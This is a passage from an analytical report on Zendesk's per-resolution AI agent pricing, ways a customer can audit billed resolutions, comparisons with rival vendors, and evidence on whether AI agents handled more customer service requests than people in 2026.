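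Zendesk made the change to show how much work the AI agents handle. The 65% rate measures that if "handle" means keeping a request away from human agents. It is a poor measure of service because it includes all 1,700 customers who left without a solution. Anyone comparing vendors or years needs to know which rate each figure represents.

### List prices, allowances and overage

The $1.50 is a list price, and a shop of this size might pay a different one. Tutova reports that customers can buy up to 10,000 resolutions a year in advance, which this shop would use up in two months. At the pay-as-you-go price of $2, the month would cost $9,970. Large customers have reason to bargain, and Zendesk's list prices in spring 2024 included a volume discount, from $1.50 to $1.00 for purchases above 5,000.

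Zendesk is moving customers to a system in which they spend a dollar balance instead of a number of resolutions. During the transition, new customers negotiate their prices, and Zendesk promises existing customers no increase. After the transition, it will give 30 days' notice before the new prices apply. Each tier can have its own price, and two of the three are currently free. Zendesk could start charging for contained resolutions without redesigning anything, so a buyer should ask for a contract that fixes the price of those resolutions at zero.

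Zendesk's ordinary plans include a credit of $2 to $10 per seat each month, depending on the plan, up to $5,000 a year. Unused credit expires at the end of the month. If each human agent settles 20 requests a day, this shop needs about nine agents for its 3,500 escalations. Nine seats on the Suite Professional plan include $45 of credit a month, enough for 30 resolutions.

When the balance runs out, the AI agents normally keep working and Zendesk bills the extra use. The shop can choose to pause them instead, but customers of the Forethought product can't, because Zendesk has fixed their setting to allow the extra charges. Their plans don't include a balance either, so they are more exposed to a sudden rise in requests. One participant in the 2024 thread worried that a competitor could run up a company's bill with a script that started thousands of trivial conversations. The newer check should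 reject many of these, but a script that sends a sensible question and then stops replying might still pass.

### How a customer can audit the check

Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, considers Zendesk's claim of verified resolutions "unverifiable" without something like Quality Score, a tool that Zendesk says analyses all conversations by AI and human agents. But Quality Score is also Zendesk's, so a shop that used it would still be relying on the seller's assessment. The shop can find out more by having its own staff judge a random sample of conversations.

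Zendesk provides most of the necessary data. Its dashboard has a table of individual resolutions, which it keeps for up to two years, and the records start on 4 March 2026 (Zendesk, 2026). The table gives each resolution's ticket number if the shop has turned on tickets for AI agent conversations. For accounts on the new system, it also gives the tier, according to Zendesk. The shop should not draw its sample from the standard report on automated resolutions, because Zendesk warns that this report leaves out messaging channels. It should also save a copy of the table each month, because Zendesk has had to correct wrong usage counts before, though Zendesk says in *Question about adjustments to my automated resolution usage* that the error did not affect any invoices.

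Say the shop draws 400 of the month's 4,985 verified resolutions at random. Two employees read each conversation separately and decide whether the AI agent settled the request. Zendesk's software displays the reason for each tier, but the reviewers should look at it only after they have decided. They find 24 failures, or 6%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) = 0.023

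or 2.3 percentage points.

However, the reviewers, like Zendesk's model, can't tell from a transcript that a parcel never came. So the shop also contacts some of the customers behind the 376 conversations that looked settled. Of the 94 who reply, 3 (3.2%) say they still had the problem. At that rate, the 376 would include another 12 failures, raising the estimate to 36 in 400, or 9%.

Because this figure depends partly on only 94 answers, the margin of error grows to about 4 points. The error rate is probably between 5% and 13%, which means the shop paid between $370 and $970 for requests that the AI agent did not settle. Annoyed customers may be more likely to reply, which would make the estimate too high. The shop can reduce this bias by searching its phone records and order system for later complaints from everyone in the sample, including people who did not answer.

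A sample of billed conversations can reveal only errors in Zendesk's favour. To find errors in its own favour, the shop could check 200 of the 1,515 contained resolutions in the same way. If the AI agent had settled 32 of them, or 16%, the shop would estimate from both samples that about 4,780 requests were settled, close to the true 4,800. The shop would then have a success rate that did not depend on Zendesk's model.

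A customer who disagrees with a tier can contact Zendesk's support department. That may work for a few tickets, but a customer who estimates from an audit that 9% of the bill is wrong still won't know which of the other 4,585 conversations are affected. A large buyer should therefore agree in advance on a remedy for errors found in an audit, such as a credit proportional to the error rate.

### Zendesk Unlimited

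Zendesk Unlimited, the plan without seat fees available from November 2026, also changes what Zendesk counts. Customers spend their "Outcome Budget" on two kinds of results. A conversational outcome is a customer's issue resolved in a Zendesk conversation, "whether by AI, a human, or both". An operational outcome is a back-office task that AI completes. Tutova reports prices "from" $0.99 for a conversational outcome and $0.15 for an operational one.

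So Unlimited also charges for the work of the shop's own employees. In the invented month, the 4,985 verified resolutions would cost $4,935.15, and the 3,500 escalated requests would add $3,465 if human agents settled them all. The total would be $8,400.15, 12% more than before, even though the price per request is 34% lower.

In return, the shop no longer pays for seats. At the earlier example price of $100 per seat, nine seats cost $900 a month. The old plan would then total $8,332.50 ($7,477.50 plus $900, minus the $45 balance), almost the same as Unlimited. With ten seats, Unlimited would be slightly cheaper. A shop with many part-time or seasonal employees, who each need a seat but settle few requests, could save much more.

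The plans differ more when the AI agent improves. If it settled 1,000 of the escalated requests itself and all of them passed the check, the old plan would cost $1,500 more, less whatever the shop saved on seats. The bill under Unlimited would stay the same because Zendesk charges $0.99 either way, and the shop would keep the full saving in wages.

Several unknowns could change this comparison:

- **The base fee.** Zendesk promises "a low upfront investment" but gives no amount. A fee of $500 a month would bring the total to $8,900.15.
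- **The starting prices.** "From $0.99" may apply only to some plans or to large budgets.
- **The count of back-office tasks.** If 2,000 conversations each lead to one task, such as a refund, the shop pays another $300. If Zendesk counts three steps in each refund as three tasks, it pays $900.
- **The check on human agents.** Zendesk assesses outcomes for quality and completeness before they count towards the budget, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Zendesk launches outcome AI platform with new pricing*. How it will decide that a person settled a request is unclear, and so is the meaning of "eligible".

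AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026) recommends asking what happens when the budget runs out and what three times as many conversations would cost. Both questions are sensible, even though AIFind earns commissions on some of the competing products it lists.

### What rivals count

Fin, the AI agent of Zendesk's competitor Intercom, also costs $0.99 per outcome, with a minimum of $49 a month that includes 50 outcomes. Intercom counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms that it is or doesn't reply for 24 hours after the last answer, a third of Zendesk's waiting time. Its published rules don't require a language model to confirm that the answer worked. The shop therefore pays $0.99 even when a customer leaves in frustration without asking for more help.

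Intercom cancels the charge for a Fin resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. The shop would get its money back for Monday's parcel question if the customer complained in that conversation on Friday, but not if the customer phoned or started a new one. Zendesk's description of its tiers does not mention a similar safeguard.

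Intercom also charges for some escalations. If Fin completes a procedure that the shop wrote to end with a handover to a human agent, that is a paid outcome. Escalations are free when the customer asks for a person or Fin detects frustration.

The table applies these rules to the invented month. It assumes that Fin would do exactly as well as Zendesk's AI agent, that no customer returns and that no escalation comes from a procedure.

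| Pricing | What counts | Number billed | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk, bought in advance | Verified resolutions | 4,985 | $7,477.50 |
| Zendesk, pay as you go | Verified resolutions | 4,985 | $9,970.00 |
| Zendesk Unlimited | Requests settled by AI, a person or both | 8,485 | $8,400.15 plus any base fee, seats included |
| Fin | Confirmed answers and 24 hours of silence | 6,500 | $6,434.50 |

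Fin doesn't settle 26% of the requests it charges for as resolutions, compared with 8.5% for Zendesk. Fin is still cheaper, at $1.34 per settled request against Zendesk's $1.56, and Zendesk would have to lower its price to about $1.29 to match it. A strict definition of a resolution is worth paying for only up to a point, and buyers should compare the cost per settled request. Fin's bill would fall by $495 if 500 customers returned to their conversations, and rise by the same amount if 500 escalations came from procedures.

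Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67% among more than 7,000 teams. Fin counts a request as resolved when the customer stops replying, so this rate is most comparable to the 65% that ended without a human agent in the hypothetical month, not the 49.9% that Zendesk verified.

Other sellers use different units. Decagon charges per conversation or per resolution, according to Sacra's *Outcome-based support pricing threatens Intercom*. A price per conversation avoids disputes over what counts as resolved, but the shop pays for all 10,000 conversations, including the failures. Among smaller products, AIFind lists Quickchat AI at $0.50 or more per resolution for large customers, and Text at $49.50 for 50 extra resolutions, or $0.99 each.

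### What the seller gains from a lenient check

Charging per resolved request gives Zendesk a good reason to improve its AI agents. When it charged only for seats, it earned the same whether or not the software resolved a request. Now it earns $1.50 more each time an AI agent resolves a request that a human agent would otherwise have handled.

But Zendesk earns nothing from an escalation, so it also gains if the AI agent keeps a customer who should be talking to a person. The shop can counter this because it controls much of the escalation policy. However, the shop may be tempted to let the AI agent do nearly all the work on a refund and have an employee click the final button, which turns a paid resolution into a free assisted escalation. Intercom's charge for completed procedures removes most of that advantage, as does Unlimited, which costs the same whoever finishes the job. Unlimited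 also gives Zendesk less reason to keep customers away from human agents, but it weakens the reward for better AI agents.

Neither plan removes Zendesk's conflict of interest in the check. If Zendesk made its model more lenient, so that it passed 35% of unsettled requests instead of 25%, it would bill another 170 conversations in the hypothetical month and earn $255 more. There is no sign that Zendesk has done this, and it would risk losing customers if they found out. The model could also become more lenient by accident, for example if Zendesk replaced it with a newer one.

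The shop would have trouble noticing that the share of billed requests that were not settled had risen from 8.5% to 11.5%. With 400 conversations sampled before the change and 400 after it, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise. Twenty shops of this size could pool their samples and measure the difference to within about 1 point. An outside auditor with access to many customers' conversations could do the same, and could also test the evaluation model on a fixed set of cases each time Zendesk changed the model.

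## Whether AI agents handled more requests than people in 2026

When Zendesk announced the Forethought deal in March 2026, it said it expected "autonomous AI to handle more service interactions than humans this year". Whether that forecast is correct depends on which requests one counts and what it means to handle them.

### What counts as handling a request

Zendesk called the change "a structural shift in customer service", which suggests that its forecast covered every company that handles customer requests. The count would then have to include banks and phone companies whose call centres Zendesk has no data on. A forecast about Zendesk's own 80,000 customers would be much easier to check, because Zendesk has the records.

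"Handle" is also a broader term than "resolve". In the hypothetical month of 10,000 conversations, the AI agent kept 6,500 away from human agents but resolved only 4,800. By either measure, it handled more than the human agents, who received only the other 3,500.

The result changes if the shop has other channels. Suppose the 10,000 conversations are all chats, and human agents also settle 5,000 phone calls and emails. If they settle all the escalated chats too, people settle 8,500 requests and the AI agent settles 4,800. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Zendesk* (2025) describes a retailer whose software automatically resolved 56% of live chats. Chat made up only 15% of the retailer's volume, so those chats were 8.4% of all its requests. The retailer had also automated questions about orders on its phone line, so the automated share of all its requests was somewhat higher.

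Customers have also begun to use their own AI assistants to run errands, which complicates the count. If an assistant checks on a late parcel every three hours for two days, the shop's AI agent answers 16 requests, where the customer might have written once. If these exchanges count, AI agents can handle more requests than people do without taking over any of people's work. Eggemeier, Zendesk's chief executive, told Tutova that exchanges between AI agents "could be the majority of interactions next year".

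Many customer service questions never reach the company. *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner in February and March 2026. People were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot to solve a service problem. Someone who asks a general chatbot how to return a pair of boots has received customer service from AI, but the shop has no record of it.

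### How 80% and 30% can both be true

According to Zendesk's figures, AI agents settle far more than half of requests, but the share in the Forrester study that Zendesk paid for is far below half.

| Date | AI's share | Which requests |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 30% in the third year of use | All inquiries at a model company that Forrester built from interviews |
| March 2026 | Over 80%, "routinely" | Interactions across "a broad customer base" |
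| 12 November 2026 | Up to 84% | Service requests at customers using the Outcome AI Platform |
| 30 November 2026 | 80 to 90% | Support interactions at Zendesk's most advanced customers |

The "up to 84%" in Zendesk's November announcement is a maximum, so it would be true even if only one customer reached that level. Eggemeier's 80 to 90% covers only the customers who have gone furthest. Zendesk's March claim is the broadest, but the company did not say how many customers it covered. The company also described human and AI agents as "working in concert", so people may have helped with some of those requests.

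The March claim is also hard to reconcile with the forecast in the same announcement. If AI agents were already resolving over 80% of all requests at Zendesk's customers, they were handling more requests than people there before the forecast was made. Either the 80% covered only some of the requests, or the forecast was about the whole industry.

For its study, Forrester interviewed eight managers at seven Zendesk customers and combined their answers into one imaginary company with revenue of $1.5 billion and 225 human agents. AI resolves 10% of this company's inquiries in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. The real companies reached 50 to 56% on the types of inquiry they had automated, but much less overall. Software resolved 35% of all inquiries at one services firm, a figure that a manager there said they "still struggle to believe".

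Zendesk had no reason to pay for a figure that was too low, so 30% is fairly good evidence of what an ordinary customer could expect in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence for late 2026, because the language models have improved a great deal since those interviews.

Both sets of figures can be right because they describe different customers. Suppose the advanced customers receive 10% of all requests and their AI agents settle 85% of them, while the other customers' agents settle 30%. The total is

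0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 30% = 35.5%

For AI to settle more than half of all requests, the advanced customers would have to account for over 36% of the volume. That threshold depends on the share of requests AI settles for the other customers.

| AI's share at the other customers | Total if advanced customers have 10% of requests | Volume that advanced customers need for AI to pass half |
|---|---|---|
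| 20% | 26.5% | 46% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 36% |
| 40% | 44.5% | 22% |

A few very large companies could have 36% of the volume, so the calculation doesn't rule the forecast out. But large customers can also lower the overall share that AI settles. If nine small shops each get 1,000 requests and AI settles 85% of them, while one large retailer gets 50,000 and AI settles 30%, the average of the ten rates is almost 80%, but AI settles only 38% of all the requests. Averaging across customers can therefore produce a figure like Zendesk's without AI settling most requests.

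Zendesk's totals for 2025 allow a rough check. It reported 788 million AI interactions and said that about 1.7 billion people used its software to reach an organisation. If each of those people made at least one request, AI handled at most 46% of requests that year, and a smaller share if many people made several.

### What service leaders and customers report

Zendesk's competitors also benefit from high figures, so surveys by a firm that doesn't sell AI agents are more useful. Gartner's are the best of these, although they measure staffing and opinions rather than the share of requests that AI handles.

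In October 2025, 20% of 321 customer service leaders said they had cut human agents because of AI, according to Gartner (2025). Another 55% were handling more requests with stable staffing. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reports that more than 80% of organisations in the survey expected to reduce their number of human agents.

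Few companies had cut human agents because of AI by summer 2026. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of the 275 leaders Gartner surveyed that July and August had done so, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. The margin of error for samples of this size is about 5 points, so the rise from 20% to 21% is too small to show a real change. If the companies that made cuts were typical in size, they removed about 3.5% of all human agents at the surveyed companies (0.21 × 16.7%).

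That probably understates the effect of AI, because a company can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone. In the summer survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze. In an earlier survey, published by Gartner (2026) in April, 63% reported reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left. Some of these leaders may not have thought of that as a cut caused by AI.

Companies can also cut too many staff. In the summer survey, 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier reductions and 11% planned to. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. By summer, at most a third of the 21% that had made such cuts had rehired, which was still short of the predicted half.

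*AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the 275 leaders, or about 11 people, had got the return they expected from AI. More would probably have been satisfied if most companies had handed the bulk of their requests to AI agents, although an agent can handle most requests and still disappoint, for instance if it costs more than planned.

In Gartner's survey of 3,566 customers, half found service easier when companies used generative AI, and 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). Zendesk's own survey found a similar figure, 84%. Customers who want that option may not use it, so these answers don't establish an upper limit on the share of requests AI can handle.

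Zendesk's *72% of UK Business Leaders Expect AI Agents to Outnumber Human Agents* (2026) compares the number of AI agents with the number of human agents. This is weak evidence of how many requests each group handles, because a single AI agent can hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Call centre jobs

Employment offers another test, because companies would need far fewer people if AI had taken over most requests and the total had stayed the same. Call centre employment worldwide has fallen slowly and is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The firm found year-on-year declines in each of the last eight quarters, with the steepest in the latest, and in no other quarter since 2009.

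The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots, but interest rates and other conditions also changed in those years. Revelio Labs offers better evidence by comparing call centres with other office work, since a general slowdown would have affected both. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT appeared, call centre employment stalled or declined while other white-collar employment kept growing.

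The decline is costly for call centre workers. Half of those in these countries who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move to technical support, software and similar fields, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher.

Contact centres and related business services in the Philippines, a hub of the industry, still added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion.

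These findings are compatible. The worldwide decline began in rich countries, and a company that closes a call centre in Ohio may give half the work to software and half to Manila. The Philippine figures are also for 2025, while the steepest worldwide drop came later. The Philippine industry originally aimed to have 2.5 million workers by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. The Straits Times regards the lower figure partly as a correction of an ambitious plan, and notes that proposed American limits on offshoring may also be holding back hiring.

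If the forecast covers the whole industry, it requires a large increase in total requests resolved. Suppose that at the peak in December 2023, AI resolved 100 of every 1,000 requests and people resolved 900. If people's output has fallen in line with call centre employment, they now resolve 852. For AI to match them, the total must have grown to 1,704, or by 70% in less than three years. If AI tools have also made each person 15% more productive, as a 2025 study of support staff found, people now resolve 980 and the total must have almost doubled.

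The result depends on how many requests AI already settled in 2023. If it settled 300 of every 1,000, the total would have to grow by only 33%, not counting the gain in productivity. Call centres, where people mostly talk on the phone, are also only part of customer service. Still, AI could have overtaken people across the industry only if the number of requests rose a great deal.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

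Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of AI handling more customer chats than people. Its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month in 2024, about two-thirds of all chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. Its total staff shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

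In 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had focused too much on cost. Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas* quotes him as saying that this led to "lower quality" and reports that Klarna would now invest in human support. Klarna began testing a scheme in which people answer customers remotely, on flexible terms like those of Uber drivers. According to eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, Klarna planned for these workers to replace the "few thousand human agents" it employed through contractors.

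A share of requests can be very different from a share of work. If "a few thousand" means 3,000 contractors, the assistant did about 19% of the work (700 of 3,700 agents' worth), although it handled two-thirds of the chats. The 19% is only a rough guide, because the contractors probably also answered calls and emails, and the two figures come from different years. But chatbots usually get the quick questions. One manager in Forrester's study said that the 30% of tickets software could resolve at his company would have taken human agents much less than 30% of their time.

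Klarna has since reversed its plan to rely on ever fewer staff, but it has not moved the chats back from AI to people. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026, Klarna estimated its AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. In February, Siemiatkowski said that a growing share of Klarna's staff would be supporting customers, according to Mukherjee's *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue* (2026). The value of purchases made through Klarna had risen by 32% in a year, so there was probably more work for both the assistant and human agents.

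Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a more basic mistake in July 2025, when it announced that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and made 45 call centre jobs unnecessary. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised, and acknowledged that the jobs were not redundant. The bot may well have been answering many calls, but the bank still needed the 45 people to answer the rest.

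### More requests, and not always fewer jobs

When service becomes faster and cheaper, people use it more. Eggemeier, who heads a company that sells AI agents, told Tutova that he had contacted companies' customer service about ten times in a week, more than in the whole previous year. He is not a typical customer, but the effect is plausible. Someone who wouldn't spend 20 minutes on hold to ask whether a shoe runs small may well ask if the answer comes in seconds.

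Suppose the shoe shop gets 10,000 requests a month, of which its AI agent settles 3,000 and its human agents 7,000. Once customers find that answers are instant, they send another 8,000 simple questions a month, and the AI agent settles them all. Its share rises from 30% to 61%, or 11,000 of 18,000 requests, but the human agents still have 7,000 to settle.

AI can also handle requests that nobody was answering. In Forrester's model, the company receives 3 million inquiries a year, but its 225 human agents have time for only about 2.25 million. The other 750,000 require overtime or extra staff, or go unanswered. In the first year, the AI agents resolve about 256,000 inquiries, roughly a third of that excess.

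Even so, by the third year the company needs 135 human agents instead of the 273 it would have needed without Zendesk. Better help pages and quicker handling account for much of the difference. If the AI agents resolved nothing, the same formula would give about 193 human agents, so the AI agents replace about 58 people in the model.

Whether jobs grow or shrink therefore depends on how much demand rises as costs fall. The Straits Times notes that lower costs could bring Philippine firms new contracts, but that if demand rises only slightly, they could do the work with fewer people. For jobs to grow, the extra demand must also include some hard requests. If customers only ask more parcel questions, as in the shoe shop, AI handles a larger share of requests and firms don't hire more people.

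### The forecast in December 2026

If Eggemeier's figures are right, AI agents now clearly handle more requests than people do at Zendesk's most advanced customers. Klarna's assistant handled more chats than people did two years before the forecast. AI quite possibly now handles most chats at companies that have set it up well.

It is uncertain whether AI agents handled more requests than people across all of Zendesk's customers in 2026. If AI interactions doubled that year, matching the growth Zendesk expects in its AI bookings, they reached about 1.6 billion. Assuming people handled as many requests as in 2025, AI would have handled more than they did only if the 1.7 billion users of 2025 made fewer than about 1.4 requests each on average. Many people contact a shop or an IT department more often than that, so AI probably still handled fewer, but somewhat faster growth would have put it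 ahead. Zendesk could settle the question by publishing how many requests its customers received in 2026 on all channels and how many of them AI resolved without a person.

The forecast was probably wrong for customer service as a whole if it covered only requests made by people and resolved by AI. Call centre employment has fallen too little for AI to have handled most of those requests, and only a fifth of service leaders report cutting staff because of AI. The forecast may be right if it also covers requests from customers' own AI assistants, but nobody has published a reliable count of those.

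## What Zendesk has delivered and how a customer can choose

Besides its forecast for the whole market, Zendesk promised five capabilities in March 2026 that customers can check against its products: specialised agents, agents that improve themselves, workflows that run without a person, phone calls, and computer use.

### Five promises by December

Early access lets customers try a product before its full release. At general availability, any customer with the right plan can buy it. The dates below for Forethought's Solve and Discover are when Zendesk began selling them.

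| Promise | Product | Date | Status | Link to Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agents | Industry Agents and Custom Agents | September 2026 | Probably generally available | None stated |
| Self-improvement | Forethought Discover | June 2026 | Generally available, as an add-on | Forethought's own |
| Self-improvement | Self-Improving Zendesk | November 2026 | Probably generally available | None stated |
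| Autonomous workflows | Forethought Solve | June 2026 | Generally available | Forethought's own |
| Autonomous workflows | Procedures in Zendesk's AI agents | In standard plans from May 2026 | Generally available | Older than the purchase |
| Autonomous workflows | Advanced Action Flows | October 2026 | Early access at the end of October | None stated |
| Voice | Forethought Solve | June 2026 | Generally available | Forethought's own |
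| Voice | Zendesk's voice agents | Early access planned for January 2026 | Sources disagree | Older than the purchase |
| Computer use | Forethought's Browser Agent | 2025 | Unclear | Forethought's own |

Self-Improving Zendesk and Specialized Agents are most likely generally available, but a buyer should get that in writing. Zendesk indicates availability with numbered footnotes, and the numbers change meaning between announcements. In November it put a 2 on both products, a 1 on Bridge, which connects outside AI tools to its software, and a 3 on the Open Service Directory, which helps people's AI assistants find a company's official support channel. In October 2025, 1 had meant early access, 2 general availability and 3 "launching soon". By May 2026, 3 meant early access "this summer", which makes no sense for a directory announced in November. AIFind lists Bridge as early access and the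 directory as launching soon, which fits the October 2025 key, where 2 means general availability.

The release status of voice is also uncertain. In May, Zendesk promised to make an expanded version of its voice agents, with more than 60 languages, generally available within the quarter. Gulrajani's *Zendesk Bets on AI That Solves, Not Just Deflects* described voice as generally available, but Zendesk still labelled it early access in its guide after the Forethought product went on sale in June. The guide is the better evidence for voice's status at that time. The full release may well have followed by December.

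Zendesk has shown the least progress on computer use. It does not name the Browser Agent among Forethought's components, although the ability could be part of Solve. For its own agents, Zendesk has put more work into connectors, which are ready-made links to other systems. It announced 40 in May and planned more than 100 others by the end of the year. In November, Zendesk linked Bridge to Microsoft Copilot through a plugin and another connector. Connectors generally rely on an API, so they can't replace computer use. A company that needs computer use should ask to see the agent working in its own old software.

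### From the April statement to the November summit

In April, three weeks after the purchase closed, Zendesk said that Forethought would remain a separate product, outside its Suite Enterprise plans. According to Stone, Zendesk's own AI agents would stay its "primary offering". Some improvements, such as noise cancellation for phone calls, would come early, but deep integration would take several months to a year, until April 2027 at the latest.

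At its conference on 19 May, Zendesk said that its agents now worked on more channels, "in part" because of Forethought. It credited its new agents for employee service to Unleash, a search company it had bought earlier. Gulrajani, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, wrote that Zendesk's agents had absorbed Forethought's technology, but called the eight-week integration "aggressive" and advised buyers to ask which product a demonstration was using. That is good advice, because on 4 June Zendesk began selling Forethought as an independent suite, available as an add-on for its own customers and separately to everyone else (Zendesk, 2026). The launch came ten weeks after 26 March, when Zendesk had promised the agents "soon".

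Specialized Agents followed on 17 September. Zendesk began with Industry Agents for commerce, which handle orders, returns, delivery problems and refunds through systems such as Shopify and Stripe. It plans versions for financial services, media and technology. Custom Agents let a business define the job, the permitted actions and the points where a person must approve. Customers ran these agents more than a million times in seven weeks, but that figure counts runs, not resolved requests. Zendesk also reported that "some" customers' resolution rates had risen by 10%. For a company at 50%, that could mean a rise to 55% if Zendesk meant per cent, or to 60% if it meant percentage points.

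In October, Zendesk launched AI agents for employee service, along with Advanced Action Flows, the workflows they use for jobs such as setting up a new employee's laptop and accounts. Salivio (2026), in *Zendesk launches AI tools to automate employee support*, reported the launch on 20 October. According to Zendesk, 300 customers ran 6 million workflows in the first five weeks of early access. That is an average of 20,000 per customer, or about 570 a day, so at least some customers were using the software heavily.

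Zendesk's estimate that this saved 500,000 hours is much weaker evidence. Zendesk assumed that each of the 6 million runs saved five minutes. If half the runs only passed data between systems and saved no time, the figure would be 250,000 hours. Administrators describe each workflow in ordinary language before the software builds it, so people still decide what work to automate. *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the products were still in early access on 29 October and that Zendesk expected general availability within weeks.

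Self-Improving Zendesk, announced at the company's AI Summit on 10 November, is partly a new name for tools that customers already had. It includes Admin Copilot, generally available since May, as well as Quality Score and an analytics tool, both announced in May. It also includes AI Agent Launchpad, which helps teams find requests to automate and then build and test agents for them. GitLab's *Admin Copilot* (2026) records that the software company, a large Zendesk customer, had switched on the assistant's conversational help in its live system by July, but the page doesn't report any results. No source links Self-Improving Zendesk to Forethought's technology, even though self-improvement was the main reason Zendesk gave for the purchase.

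As of late October, Forethought was still available both under Zendesk's name and as a standalone product, according to *Forethought AI Review 2026* (Díaz, 2026), a post on another AI vendor's blog. Customers could buy nearly everything Zendesk had promised, but largely as two separate sets of products.

### Did the purchase save a year?

Zendesk said that buying Forethought brought its plans forward by more than a year. Readers can roughly check that claim for each capability against the releases since March.

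For autonomous workflows, the saving was probably small. Zendesk was already piloting its own a year before the purchase, according to OpenAI. Sacra's *Zendesk Bundling Narrows Overlay Wedge* reports that Zendesk added multi-step procedures and API actions to its standard plans on 11 May 2026. That was 46 days after the purchase closed, too soon for Forethought's code to have contributed much. Zendesk had also announced voice agents before the purchase, with open early access planned for January, according to SoftwareReviews' *Zendesk AI Summit Introduces Resolution Platform and Voice AI Agents*. Forethought may have improved them, but it didn't give Zendesk its first voice product.

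The purchase clearly let Zendesk serve companies on other help desks sooner. Forethought could serve them from the day the deal closed, just under six months before Zendesk launched its own specialised agents for Salesforce and ServiceNow in September. The time saved could be greater if Forethought's engineers helped build those agents, but Zendesk has not said that they did.

A saving of more than a year is most plausible for computer use and for drafting procedures from old tickets, where Zendesk had less technology of its own. That saving would depend on both working well in products that customers can buy, and the Browser Agent's status is unclear. The claim may be true for part of Zendesk's plans, but the public record doesn't support it for all five capabilities.

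### Two products for the same job

In May, Forrester's Leggett wrote that Zendesk's acquisitions had resulted in "many overlapping capabilities". A comparison of Forethought's components with Zendesk's own tools supports this.

| Job | Forethought | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to customers | Solve | AI agents |
| Helping human agents | Assist | Agent Copilot |
| Sorting tickets | Triage | Intelligent triage |
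| Checking quality | Agent QA and AI QA | Quality Score |
| Finding gaps | Discover | Knowledge Copilot and Admin Copilot |

Because the products overlap, a business that uses both has to update the same policies in each. Suppose the shoe shop has Forethought answer the phone and Zendesk's agent answer chats, and then cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. If the staff update only Zendesk's procedure, callers will still hear that they have 30 days.

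Zendesk also has to maintain two sets of overlapping products, which gives it a reason to retire one. It has recently retired several of its older products. It declared its "Essential" AI agents outdated on 11 May 2026, stopped fixing their bugs on 31 August and will remove them on 31 December. Customers have less than eight months between the declaration and the removal, compared with almost 23 months for customers of its older bot builder.

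Nothing indicates that Forethought is next. It earns money from companies that don't use Zendesk's help desk, which is a good reason to keep it. But that reason has weakened since September, because Zendesk's specialised agents can now run on some of the help desks those companies use.

Gulrajani warns that problems between acquired products tend to appear in large deployments rather than in demonstrations. A shop can look for them by having someone phone about a late parcel, continue by email and then ask for a person. The human agent should see the whole history in one ticket, and the shop should not be billed for two resolutions.

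### A Forethought customer on another help desk

If the shoe shop runs Forethought on Salesforce's help desk and is satisfied with it, the shop should probably stay there. Its Autoflows already work, and Zendesk has promised to continue the service. Moving would require rebuilding the API connections and repeating the acceptance test.

The main risk is that the shop's interests now differ from Zendesk's. Zendesk would like the shop to move to its help desk, and may give new features to its own agents first. Salesforce has less reason to accommodate a competitor's AI agent. The shop should therefore renew for one year instead of three and see which product Zendesk improves in that time.

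If Forethought falls behind, the shop can test Zendesk's Custom Agents or another seller's AI agent while keeping Salesforce as its help desk.

### A Zendesk customer with working agents

A company that already uses Zendesk's own agents should normally keep them. Its plan includes them, with extra charges only for resolutions beyond the allowance, and Zendesk has called them its main product. Customers still on the Essential version urgently need to move off it, because it ends on 31 December 2026.

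Forethought is worth adding only for something the company's current agents do badly. Kharisma (2026), in *Forethought AI agent review 2026*, published by the competitor eesel AI, describes its price as an access fee plus charges for resolutions, with no public figures. Suppose the shop gets 600 refund requests a month, of which Zendesk's agent settles 300 and Forethought's would settle 420. If a human agent costs the shop $6 per request and either AI agent costs $1.50, the other 120 resolutions save

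120 × ($6.00 − $1.50) = $540 a month

The shop would lose money on the change if the access fee were above $540, even before counting the cost of maintaining a second set of procedures. It should also find out how many of the 120 it could gain by improving its existing refund procedure.

Waiting could also save money, because some of Forethought's features could reach Zendesk's own agents by April 2027 if the integration goes to plan. A company that signs a three-year contract for the add-on now might pay separately for something its plan will later include. A company losing money every week because its agent can't handle phone calls has less reason to wait, provided Forethought does better in a test.

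### A new buyer

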